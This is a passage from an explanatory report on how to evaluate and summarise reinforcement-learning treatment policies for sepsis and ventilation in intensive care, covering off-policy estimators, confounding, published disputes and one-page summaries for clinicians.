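| 50% | 31 | 0.1 | 0.004 |

Even these counts are too generous, because the remaining patients have unequal weights. A common formula for the effective sample size is

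(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose ten patients match, nine with a weight of 3 and one with a weight of 60. The effective sample size is 87²/3,681, or about 2. If the first nine all survived, the estimated survival rate, calculated by dividing the survivors' weight by the total weight, is 100% if the tenth patient survived and 31% if she died.

Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients is called weighted importance sampling. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) explains that this makes estimates less variable but introduces some bias. The AI Clinician's developers used this version.

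In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) counted how many patients could be used to evaluate a similar sepsis policy. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Estimates that were not divided by the total weight varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to +100.

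### Why aggressive policies are the hardest to test

The further a policy departs from practice, the fewer patients there are whose recorded treatment matches it. If clinicians choose the recommended action 5% of the time, 50 patients in 1,000 match after one step and two or three after two. Komorowski and colleagues offer the reassurance that clinicians chose most of the AI Clinician's recommended actions more than 5% of the time, but this applies to single decisions and is of little help in judging whole courses of treatment. Zhao describes the distance between a policy and recorded practice as an indicator of how much of the proposed treatment is untested, and is particularly concerned about aggressive policies.

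The patients whose treatment matches a policy may also be unusual. Those who received the highest doses throughout were probably among the sickest, and a policy of never giving fluid or a vasopressor matches only patients who needed neither. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. The same selection could explain why giving no drugs ranked above the full model in Drudi and colleagues' evaluation.

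Keeping a policy close to recorded practice makes it easier to test, but the evaluation can still depend on few patients. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action, only 167 of the 3,855 patients had a weight above zero and so counted toward the result. They suggest policies that offer several options with different probabilities, which would give more patients a weight above zero. A doctor would choose among the options, so the evaluation would also have to reflect those choices.

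### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation uses every patient, including those whose doctors disagreed with the policy. It has four steps:

1. Start with a rough estimate of each action's Q-value.
2. For each recorded step, calculate the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the treatment the policy would choose next.
3. Fit a new model to these targets, and repeat until the estimates settle.
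4. Average the Q-values of the policy's first recommendations across patients.

Fitted Q-evaluation computes its target using the treatment the policy would choose next, while Q-learning uses the one with the highest estimated value. If no similar patient received the policy's choice, the model must still extrapolate its value, and any error carries back to earlier steps, as in Q-learning. Importance sampling would reveal this problem through a small effective sample size, but fitted Q-evaluation has no comparable check.

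Confounding can also produce a convincing but misleading result. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for preventing blood clots in 44,894 stroke patients, using five families of algorithms and 14 rewards. Fitted Q-evaluation showed a small improvement over doctors of 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration raised the improvement to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), but the reward was confounded and the study's overall result was null. A standard check also suggested that only a very strong unmeasured factor could explain away the improvement, but neither that check nor a small p-value protects against a fault in the reward.

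Converting a value into a death rate can expose an impossible estimate. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the value is roughly

γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

where T is the average number of steps and m is mortality. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, γ was 0.95, T was 13 and mortality was 21%, which gives clinicians a value of 30. Even with no deaths, the value would be only about 51. A simulation based on the training records put the learned policy at about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in about half the usual time.

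### The U-shaped plot

Some studies plot mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality is usually lowest where the difference is zero, but this doesn't establish that patients do best when doctors follow the policy. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve for their learned policy, a policy that chose at random and one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

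For the policy that never treats, the difference is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality is lowest at zero. The other policies produce similar curves because most recorded doses are small and a few are very large. For example, the four lower vasopressor levels in Jia and colleagues' sepsis policy had typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135 and 0.27 µg/kg/min. A patient who received 1.0 would be at least 0.73 from zero on the plot whichever of these the policy recommended.

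Averaging over a stay also lets opposite differences in dose cancel out. As Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge, a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match in their plot. They drew a second version using absolute differences, which fixes the cancellation but not the confounding. Anyone who presents such a plot should add the curves for random treatment and no treatment. If those look the same as the learned policy's curve, the plot is no evidence for that policy.

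### Scores that include the penalty

In Lee and colleagues' ventilation study, every policy trained with penalties on oxygen and tidal volume scored higher in simulation than its unpenalised counterpart. They suggest that aggressive policies perform worse because their method accounts for the penalties, which they consider consistent with clinical intuition. But they scored the policies with the same reward they had used in training, so the penalised policies had an advantage apart from any effect on patients.

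Based on the action counts, the unpenalised neural network lost an average of 0.34 points per step in penalties, and the penalised one lost 0.09. Over a full 72-hour stay, this gives the penalised network a lead of about 4 points. The oxygen part of the reward could rarely make up the difference, because few patients had saturation low enough to earn it.

The result confirms that the penalised policy avoids penalties. To find out whether that policy is better for patients, developers should compare the policies on survival or oxygen saturation alone, and report aggressive settings separately.

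### Estimators that disagree

Lee and colleagues also found that three evaluation methods ranked their ventilation policies differently:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Neural networks scored above decision trees |
| Weighted importance sampling | The unpenalised neural network scored particularly badly |
| Simulation from similar patients | Penalised policies scored above unpenalised ones |

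They offer a plausible explanation for each result, such as that neural networks can capture more detail. But a developer who had used only one method could have reached a different conclusion about which policy to choose.

Gottesman and colleagues found something similar with a doubly robust estimator, which uses importance sampling to correct a model's prediction. Their learned policy appeared to outperform clinicians under this estimator, but the advantage vanished under weighted importance sampling without the model. They point out that the doubly robust estimate retains some of the model's optimistic bias.

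Zhao recommends reporting several estimators alongside effective sample sizes and simple clinical baselines. Agreement between estimators suggests the calculation is sound, but they can all be wrong for the same reason if the records omit something that affected both treatment and survival. Testing on a second database may not reveal this error. Peine and colleagues estimated VentAI's value at 83.3 in one database and 84.1 in another, compared with 51.1 for clinicians, but both databases could have the same kind of confounding.

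### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues raised several of these problems soon after the AI Clinician appeared, in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They noticed that in most of the system's 500 models, giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than clinicians' treatment. They concluded that the model or its evaluation might have an underlying fault.

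Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for giving no drugs comes only from patients who received none, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician's estimate does not share this bias, because the system recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Their explanation of the no-drug result is right, but their defence of their own estimate is weaker, because a policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor and still match the treatment of only a few unusual patients.

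Jeter and colleagues also argued that the evaluation leaves out hard cases. If a patient died despite good care and the AI Clinician would have treated her differently, her death counts against the clinicians but hardly affects the AI Clinician's score. Komorowski and colleagues answered that little can be inferred when the clinicians and the AI Clinician disagree, whichever was right. In principle, importance sampling corrects for the missing cases by giving more weight to similar patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. This fails if there are almost no such patients, so whether the correction works depends on the effective sample size among severely ill patients.

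The critics' attempt to reproduce the system is less persuasive. They used 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and changed the time step to one hour. In one patient, their policy recommended no treatment for hours while mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a single example from a different model, and that the patient's own clinicians had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours. The example is weak evidence about the original system. Ji and colleagues later found stronger evidence of a fault by inspecting simulated stays using the system's public code.

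The two sides also disagreed about the second database. Jeter and colleagues calculated that 83.5% of its patients would have had sepsis, which they called absurd. Komorowski and colleagues showed that the calculation had left out 901,383 patients without sepsis, and that including them gave about 10%. Komorowski and colleagues had also excluded many hospitals with unreliable infusion records. This was reasonable, but it limited the test to hospitals with good enough records.

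Jeter and colleagues criticized the dose plots more convincingly. In the Boston data, patients who received much less fluid than recommended had nearly twice the mortality, while in the second database a shortfall of up to 1.2 litres made no difference to mortality. Komorowski and colleagues attributed this partly to the smaller Boston test set of 3,417 patients and partly to uncertainty about how much fluid helps. Even if they are right, the plots are not good evidence for a particular dose. The developers themselves called for prospective testing.

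### VentPilot's extra days off the ventilator

VentPilot, a more recent system that recommends ventilator settings, raises the same question about patients whose care happened to match its recommendations. Its developers trained it on past patients' records and intensivists' preferences. A team from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU published the VentPilot study in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on October 1, 2026.

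According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), the study included 4,296 adults, of whom 3,002 provided data for development. The researchers then compared patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations with those whose care was further away, using weights to adjust for differences between them:

| Test group | Patients | Extra ventilator-free days with closer care |
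|---|---|---|
| Seoul National University Hospital | 283 | 5.0 |
| Mayo Clinic | 1,011 | 3.1 |

Ventilator-free days are days alive and off the ventilator within a fixed period, usually 28 days. Nobody assigned these patients to receive the care VentPilot advised, so those whose care matched its advice may have had more ventilator-free days because more of them were easier to treat. Suppose easier patients average 20 ventilator-free days and harder ones average 8, whatever settings they receive. If easier patients made up 70% of the matched group and 30% of the others, the two groups would average 16.4 and 11.6 days, a difference of 4.8 days even though the advice had no effect.

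Weighting can remove this difference if the records distinguish straightforward patients from difficult ones. They may not, because a doctor might change a setting after seeing something at the bedside that nobody recorded in usable form. The larger benefit, 5.0 days, is also less certain because it comes from the smaller group.

The study also used fitted Q-evaluation, which favoured VentPilot over clinicians. Nonalgorithmic points out that this result is in units of the study's reward and is not the source of the 5.0 days. The VentPilot team acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for clinical evaluation of the system's safety, usability and effects.

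### Testing on digital twins

A simulator can show what happens after a policy changes a setting, which past records cannot. Yu and colleagues tested their ventilation policy on 98 digital twins, computer models of patients with acute respiratory failure. The simulator uses equations for airflow, gas exchange in the lungs, and blood flow to the tissues. The researchers created the twins by varying properties such as lung stiffness and airway resistance within ranges calibrated to patients at Aachen University Hospital.

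At each step, the policy chooses five ventilator settings and the simulator calculates the patient's response. Researchers can run two policies on the same digital twin, or try a dangerous setting without harming anyone. Yu and colleagues report that their policy consistently did better than other offline methods, making safer and more effective adjustments.

Testing a policy on a mathematical model of the heart and lungs can confirm that the policy responds sensibly to falling oxygen or rising airway pressure, provided the equations are accurate. The test cannot account for events the equations leave out, such as a new infection, a blocked breathing tube or a family's decision to stop treatment. It can show that a policy lowers driving pressure, but evidence that this prevents lung injury or death has to come from patients.

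The number of twins also matters. Even if the twins represent real patients perfectly, a policy that caused no dangerous events in 98 independent cases could still have a true event rate as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Rare kinds of patient therefore need separate tests.

A simulator should also be independent of the policy's training. According to Nonalgorithmic, a September 2026 review by Li and colleagues warns that testing a policy in the simulator used to optimise it provides no independent confirmation. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by training their policy on hospital records and testing it on twins built from equations of physiology. Using the same twins to choose between versions of the policy would make the test less independent.

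Other simulators are built from patient records. Chang and Kuo, in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, predict a patient's response from similar past cases and from how often each change followed each action. This method can capture patterns that are missing from the equations, but it is also subject to the records' confounding and their lack of data on rare treatments.

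### Six tests in order

Developers should set the pass marks before looking at the results, and test the policy together with its run-time filter. The order puts the tests that carry no risk to patients first:

| Test | What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Support | Count the patients behind each recommendation, and calculate the effective sample size for whole stays | Recommendations or value estimates depend on a handful of patients |
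| 2. Tendency by subgroup | Calculate signed deviations by drug, severity, other illnesses and time in the stay | A large excess or shortfall has no clinical explanation |
| 3. Hazard rate | Check the policy and clinicians against the same ceilings, floors and limits on change | The policy makes more dangerous choices, including withholding needed treatment |
| 4. Stress tests | Change the seed, time step, reward, hospital and simulator | The tendency or hazard rate depends on an arbitrary choice |
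| 5. Silent running | Run the system on live data without showing anyone its recommendations | Data arrive too late, or the system behaves differently than it did on past records |
| 6. Controlled trial | Compare care with and without the advice | Patients do worse, or the benefit is too small to justify use |

Off-policy value estimates should come after the support test because they are unreliable without enough matching patients. A high estimate should never outweigh a failure in either of the next two tests.

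Stress tests can reveal problems that a single evaluation misses. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy after grouping patients into 100 states, then repeated both steps with different random starting points for the grouping. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Zhao recommends separating training and test data by hospital and date, because random splits can hide changes in clinical practice.

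Silent running checks whether the system works with the information available when decisions are made. For example, past records may list a blood result under the time the nurse took the sample, although the laboratory reported it an hour later. A policy tested on those records would receive the result too early. Moving a system to another department can also cause data problems. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines the AI Clinician's use in emergency departments, where clinicians make important decisions about sepsis but the data may be inadequate for such a model.

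During silent running, developers can recalculate signed deviations, hazard rates and how often the filter intervenes. They cannot measure benefit, because patients still receive their usual care.

Only a controlled trial can show whether the policy's advice helps. It may be better to randomise wards or hospitals than individual patients, because doctors who learn from the advice could also use it for patients in the comparison group. The trial would measure the combined effect of the policy and the clinicians who accept or reject its recommendations. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 6,500 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 22% to 20%, and one that randomised wards would need more.

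Prospective evidence remains scarce, according to Zhao's September 2026 review. Randomised trials are more common for mobile-health systems, which choose when to send messages about exercise or medication, but these trials often measure short-term behaviour instead of lasting health. Yu and colleagues cite a survey of reinforcement-learning systems in critical care, all of which relied on retrospective off-policy evaluation.

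## Showing clinicians how a policy tends to behave

Doctors see a policy's recommendations one at a time, and a full audit can fill dozens of tables. They therefore need a short summary of the policy's tendencies before they use the system. The summary should cover which treatments the policy recommends more or less of than usual care, for which patients, by how much, and on what evidence. It should also cover which limits change the policy's recommendations.

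### From an audit to one page

Imagine that a hospital audits a sepsis policy on the records of 2,000 past patients, each with 18 four-hour decisions. The auditors have excluded patients receiving comfort care. They calculate signed deviations as described earlier, after the run-time filter has acted except where the table states otherwise:

| | SOFA below 8 | SOFA 8 or above | All |
|---|---|---|---|
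| Patients | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Norepinephrine, clinicians (µg/kg/min) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.104 |
| Norepinephrine, policy | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.146 |
| Norepinephrine deviation (95% interval) | +0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) | +0.06 (0.04 to 0.08) | +0.042 |
| The same, before the filter | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Recommendations the filter changed | 4% | 9% | 6% |
| Fluid, clinicians (mL per step) | 150 | 300 | 210 |
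| Fluid, policy | 120 | 200 | 152 |
| Norepinephrine doses with fewer than 20 similar cases | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| Norepinephrine deviation for those doses | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Norepinephrine deviation for the rest | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

The page for clinicians could read:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does it recommend more or less of? | More norepinephrine and less fluid than doctors here have usually given. |
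| For whom, and by how much? | SOFA 8 or above: on average 0.26 µg/kg/min instead of 0.20, and 200 mL of fluid every four hours instead of 300. SOFA below 8: 0.07 instead of 0.04, and 120 mL instead of 150. |
| How good is the evidence? | We measured these differences in 2,000 past patients. Nobody has yet treated patients with this system, and we do not know whether its advice improves survival. |
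| Where is it weakest? | In the sicker group, three in ten norepinephrine doses have fewer than 20 similar cases behind them. These doses produce about two-thirds of the extra norepinephrine. The screen marks them. |
| Which limits apply? | The system never shows a dose above 0.65 when mean arterial pressure is above 95, or a change of more than 0.20 in one step. These limits changed 9% of recommendations in the sicker group. |
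| Whom does this page not cover? | Patients on dialysis (we had only 40) and patients receiving comfort care. |

The page omits the overall deviation of +0.042, which describes neither group. It also gives doses instead of percentages, because percentages would draw attention to the milder group. The extra norepinephrine in that group is 75% of the usual dose, compared with 30% in the sicker group, but the absolute excess is smaller.

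A hospital can test the page before relying on it. Doctors who have read it look at several new cases and predict whether the policy will recommend more treatment than usual, less, or about the same. If they do no better than colleagues who have not read it, the page needs rewriting.

### A tendency that fits in one sentence

Kalimouttou and colleagues' vasopressin study, known as OVISS, produced a tendency that fits in one sentence: start vasopressin earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 µg/kg/min rather than 0.37. The direction was the same in all three outside databases:

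| Median norepinephrine dose when vasopressin starts | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| eICU-CRD (208 hospitals) | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| UPMC (Pennsylvania) | 0.60 | 0.20 |

"Earlier" is accurate for the norepinephrine dose, but not for the hours since the onset of shock in MIMIC-IV.

A reader of the sentence could still mistake 0.20 for a threshold, but the middle half of the rule's starting doses ran from 0.08 to 0.45. A second sentence should state that the rule would treat nearly three times as many patients as clinicians did, typically with less organ failure (a median SOFA score of 7 rather than 9).

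Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. The rule chose every hour whether to start vasopressin, for up to 120 hours after shock began. They tested it on 628 more patients from those hospitals and on the 10,217 in the outside databases. Patients whose care matched the rule in a given hour had lower odds of dying in hospital than those whose care did not (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

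CHEST Physician reported this as a 19% reduction in the odds of death compared with usual care, but both groups in the comparison received usual care. Readers could also easily mistake 19% lower odds for 19% fewer deaths. If 40% of one group died, 19% lower odds would mean that 35% of the other group died, which is a 12% lower death rate. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight.

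Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, used OVISS to demonstrate ABCDEFG, a checklist for clinicians who read such studies. The letters stand for alignment with clinical practice, benchmarking, clinician orientation, delineated purpose, ethical design, FAIR and standardised reporting, and a gut check. They praise the study's patient-centred outcome, validation in outside databases and clearly stated purpose. Their main doubts are about three of its choices.

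The reward subtracted 20 points for death and added small amounts for short-term improvements, such as 1 point for a lower norepinephrine dose. Murray and colleagues warn that these small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. Each hour of survival in intensive care also earned 1 point. In The Bottom Line's *OVISS* (2025), a review for critical-care clinicians, Hrishee Vaidya gives the example of a patient who moved to an ordinary ward after 24 hours and one who died after 44 hours. With the death penalty subtracted, both would score 24 from survival and death alone.

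The comparators were also weak. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared the rule with simple alternatives, including one that started vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min. Murray and colleagues consider that threshold clinically irrelevant because guidelines already suggest starting much sooner, and propose 0.25 instead. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a complex model is any better than an instruction to start vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose.

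The records lacked important confounders, such as the timing of antibiotics and control of the source of infection. The study's E-value was 1.46, meaning that an unmeasured factor that raised both the chance of care matching the rule and the risk of death by about 46% could explain the whole association. Murray and colleagues call this moderate robustness and conclude that fairly small unrecorded differences could have influenced the result. Their comparison with trials of vasopressin and similar drugs supports this conclusion, because the trials give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), a smaller benefit than OVISS suggests.

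Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime (2026), in *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, find it physiologically reasonable but still investigational to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches around 0.2 µg/kg/min. A tendency stated this simply is easy to test. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes hospitals that alternate between starting vasopressin at norepinephrine doses of 0.1 and 0.4 µg/kg/min. The trial can show whether a lower threshold helps on average, but not whether the OVISS model's timing is right for each patient.

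### Why importance scores do not show direction

Kalimouttou and colleagues explained their rule with SHAP values, which give each of a patient's measurements a share of the difference between the model's output for that patient and its average output. The four most important measurements were time since the onset of shock, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate. This ranking doesn't show whether the rule starts vasopressin at low or high norepinephrine doses, so readers have to get that from the table of medians.

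Three imaginary policies show what is missing. Half the patients have a lactate of 2 mmol/L and half have 4, and lactate is the only measurement that affects the norepinephrine dose:

| | Dose at lactate 2 | Dose at lactate 4 | Importance of lactate | Compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | – |
| Policy A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Less for everyone |
| Policy B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | More for everyone |
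| Policy C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | More for mild cases, less for severe |

Importance here is the average absolute SHAP value. For example, policy A's average dose is 0.15, and lactate moves each patient's dose 0.05 above or below that average, so lactate's importance is 0.05. A plot that keeps the signs would show that policy C's dose falls as lactate rises. It would not distinguish A from B, because the baseline for SHAP values is the policy's own average dose, not the doses clinicians gave.

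Developers can fix this by explaining the signed deviation instead of the dose. The starting point then becomes the average excess or shortfall, and the scores show which measurements increase or reduce it. Alternatively, they can present the scores beside a direct comparison of doses. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) does this for steroid treatment, with heatmaps that show when and how often the policy and clinicians gave each dose.

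### What other explanations convey

| Form | What clinicians see | Does it show more or less than usual care? |
|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | A few yes-or-no questions that lead to a treatment | Only if each branch also lists what clinicians gave |
| Decision regions | Groups of similar patients whom clinicians treated differently | Yes, but only where clinicians disagree |
| Example patients | Individual cases, with recommended and given doses | For those cases only |
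| Range of options | Every treatment with nearly the highest estimated value | Only if it marks the usual dose |
| Confidence and support flags | How certain the estimate is, and how many similar patients had the treatment | No |
| Importance scores | Which measurements affect the recommendation most | No |

Clinicians can read a small decision tree and question its rules. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (2026) presents one with four branches. Patients whose norepinephrine dose peaked at 0.16 µg/kg/min or less stay on norepinephrine alone if they are 60 or younger, and also receive epinephrine if they are older. Patients with a higher peak also receive a second drug, which is vasopressin if their mean arterial pressure is 57 or less and epinephrine otherwise. A doctor can see that, in the lower-dose group, a 60-year-old and a 61-year-old would be treated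 differently, and can ask why.

But a readable tree can still be wrong. Estimated mortality under this tree was 27.9% in the data used to build it and 37.9% in held-out patients. One fixed strategy, which gave every patient the same treatment, did about as well, at 37.0%.

Trees are more informative when their branches include evidence. *An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR vs TAVR* (2025) covers replacing a narrowed heart valve by open surgery or through a catheter. For each of the five groups in its tree, it lists how many patients had each procedure and how many died within five years.

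Developers can also give clinicians a decision tree of usual care to compare with the policy. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) trained trees to predict what clinicians would do. For sepsis, a single tree distinguished between treatments almost as well as a neural network with the full patient history (0.869 against 0.881, where 0.5 is guessing). They also turned the trees into policies that recommend the most common treatment in each branch. The effective sample size for evaluating the sepsis policy was 64, compared with 2 to 19 for policies from four reinforcement-learning methods.

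### Nineteen decision regions for low blood pressure

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, reduced a whole policy to one readable figure by making recommendations only where clinicians disagree. They used 15,653 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and worked in three steps:

1. Learn which measurements make two patients similar for the purpose of choosing treatment.
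2. Find the hours when mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg and similar patients received different treatments, and group them into decision regions.
3. For each region, learn whether to give nothing, fluid, a vasopressor or both. Elsewhere, follow usual practice.

This reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 regions. Zhang and colleagues learned three policies, with rewards based on survival, the risk of death and blood pressure. Clinicians' most common choice included a vasopressor in 10 of the 19 regions, and the policies recommended one in 7 or 8. The policies were therefore slightly more restrained overall, but clinical inspection of single regions found both directions:

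| Region | Patients | Clinicians | Learned policies | Clinical assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Borderline low pressure, other measurements unremarkable | A vasopressor, with or without fluid | Two of the three recommend no treatment | Restraint may be reasonable |
| 6 | Already had a lot of fluid and vasopressor, on high oxygen | A vasopressor, with or without fluid | Usually both | More fluid could enter the lungs |
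| 7 | Already had high vasopressor doses | More often a vasopressor alone | Usually both | Similar cases need review |
| 17 and 18 | The most severe low pressure | Divided | Two of the three recommend no treatment | Needs further investigation |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that patients in regions 17 and 18 were so ill that no treatment made much difference. Confounding by severity could also produce the same recommendation. One of the two policies was rewarded for raising blood pressure, which makes its advice to leave very low pressure untreated more suspicious.

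The researchers also read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had not followed the recommendations. The notes contained plans, such as weaning the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for particular choices. Inspection could therefore identify a questionable recommendation, but not what the doctors knew that was missing from the data.

The decision regions also cover the type of treatment but not the dose, and a patient who received fluid and later a vasopressor in the same region counts as having received both. If all clinicians overtreated some group in the same way, no decision region would appear for that group.

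### Choosing example patients

Examples make a policy's tendencies concrete, but the choice of examples can distort them. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes an algorithm that finds situations where two policies disagree and uses Q-values to select the most important conflicts. If one of the policies were clinicians' usual practice, the algorithm would quickly show a doctor where the system departs most from what they would do. However, these examples would also make the system look more extreme than it is, and Q-values can be highest where the data are poorest.

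For the imaginary sepsis policy, a fairer set would include a typical patient from each SOFA group, one for whom the policy recommends less norepinephrine than usual, one with few similar cases, and one whose dose the filter changed. Each example should be labeled with how common such cases are.

### Ranges, confidence and support

A single recommended dose doesn't show clinicians whether other doses were nearly as good. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) lists every treatment whose estimated value is at least 95% of the best. The estimates assume that the least valuable listed treatment is chosen at each later step. In a sepsis task with 20,940 patients, half of the states had more than one such treatment. Clinicians can then choose among them based on factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

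Whether treatments within 5% of the best value count as equivalent is a clinical judgement. If survival scores +100 and death −100, a patient whose best treatment has a value of 90 could be offered one with a value of 85.5. Ignoring discounting, survival would fall from 95% to 92.75%, or more than two extra deaths per 100 patients. For a sicker patient with a best value of 20, the margin is only half a percentage point of survival. Tang and colleagues found more options in healthier states and suggest that the choice matters less there, but the wider margin must also add to the number of options.

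In some states, very high doses of both drugs were rated nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues think these patients may have been so ill that the outcome was similar either way. A doctor shown these two options learns little about what to do, and should treat the pairing as a warning about the estimates.

Liu and colleagues add flags for confidence and data support. Their display divides possible doses into accepted, rejected and unobserved ranges. To decide which doses to reject, they relearned the Q-values from 100 resampled sets of patients and tested whether each treatment scored lower than the best one. At 99% confidence, they rejected 69.9% of the treatments that clinicians had given.

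That figure overstates the certainty, because the test depends on how many times the computer resamples. Suppose the best treatment averages 62 and another averages 60, each with a standard deviation of 5 across resamples. If they vary independently, the second treatment scores higher in 39% of random pairs. The test would accept the second treatment with 100 resamples but reject it with 1,000, even though the patient data are the same. It would be better to show doctors how often each treatment scores highest. The flag for unobserved doses avoids this problem because it depends only on a count.

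### Inspecting ventilation policies

In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) made clinical inspection the last stage of choosing a policy. Their policies set PEEP and FiO2 every hour. Using records from 1,118 intensive-care admissions of patients with COVID-19 in the Netherlands, they trained 69,120 models and evaluated each with and without a filter, which gave 138,240 policies. Of these, 17,182 had good estimated values. When the researchers rescored those 17,182 with different weights on short-term and long-term rewards, 44% failed.

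Some policies that passed still had odd tendencies. One model scored in the top tenth but gave consistently low Q-values to a PEEP of 10 to 14 cm H₂O combined with 80–100% oxygen, so it would rarely recommend that setting. This bias was not visible in the overall score, and Roggeveen and colleagues found it by plotting the Q-values of each setting. They consider it a possible reason to reject the model.

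They also drew heatmaps of how often clinicians and the policy chose each combination. These show clearly which way the policy leaned, towards higher PEEP or higher oxygen but not both together. They drew separate maps for survivors and patients who died, but maps by severity would be more useful at the bedside.

Another of their measures, delta-Q, is the Q-value of the policy's choice minus that of the doctor's. They propose alerting doctors to reassess a patient when delta-Q changes suddenly. Its sign shows which choice has the higher estimated benefit, not which is more intense, so a delta-Q of +3 could accompany a recommendation to raise oxygen or to lower it. An alert should therefore show both the policy's and the doctor's settings. It should also show how much data supports each, because an overestimated Q-value also produces a large delta-Q.

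The "king-knight" filter, named after the chess pieces, keeps recommendations within one level of the current PEEP and FiO2 and restricts when the policy may suggest stopping ventilation. This prevents sudden jumps, but if doctors keep accepting the advice, a policy that always favours more oxygen can still raise it by one level every hour, so clinicians need to know about the policy's tendency as well as the limit.

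### Does the summary match the policy?

A serious objection to all these summaries is that a complex policy may not behave as its readable description suggests. The risk is greatest with a surrogate tree, which imitates a neural network so that people can read the tree instead. Developers can measure its fidelity, the share of cases it did not train on in which the tree and the policy recommend the same treatment:

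fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[tree(s) = policy(s)]

Higher fidelity usually requires a larger tree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), a non-medical paper, uses trees 15 levels deep with about 1,800 questions each, too many for a doctor to read. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* (2026) uses three-level trees to summarise models that predict who benefits from treatments for heart failure. These trees agreed with the models 78% to 82% of the time, so they misstated the model's prediction for roughly one patient in five.

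Overall fidelity has the same weakness as an agreement score. Suppose a policy recommends the usual dose in 800 of 1,000 decisions, more in 150 and less in 50. A tree that always recommends the usual dose has 80% fidelity but misses every departure from usual care. Developers should also report fidelity among the 200 departures, and compare the policy's and the tree's average signed deviations from the usual dose in each patient group. If the policy's average excess in severely ill patients is 0.06 µg/kg/min and the tree's is 0.02, the tree understates this excess by two-thirds.

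The choice of test cases matters too. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a tree on situations that arise when the original policy acts and when the tree acts. A hospital can do this only with simulated patients. With real records, it can measure the tree's fidelity only in states that resulted from clinicians' treatment.

Developers can avoid the problem by using the readable model as the policy itself, as Matsson and colleagues do, so that the explanation always matches what the system recommends. However, this loses detail, as with the penalised ventilation trees that never recommended high oxygen for anyone. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that trees may sometimes fit the data less well than neural networks.

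A one-page summary of measured averages is more modest, since it describes groups without predicting each recommendation. It can still go out of date, because retraining the policy or changing the filter can alter the deviations, as can a shift in the hospital's own practice. The page should therefore state the system version and the dates of the records behind it.

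## How clinicians supervise recommendations in practice

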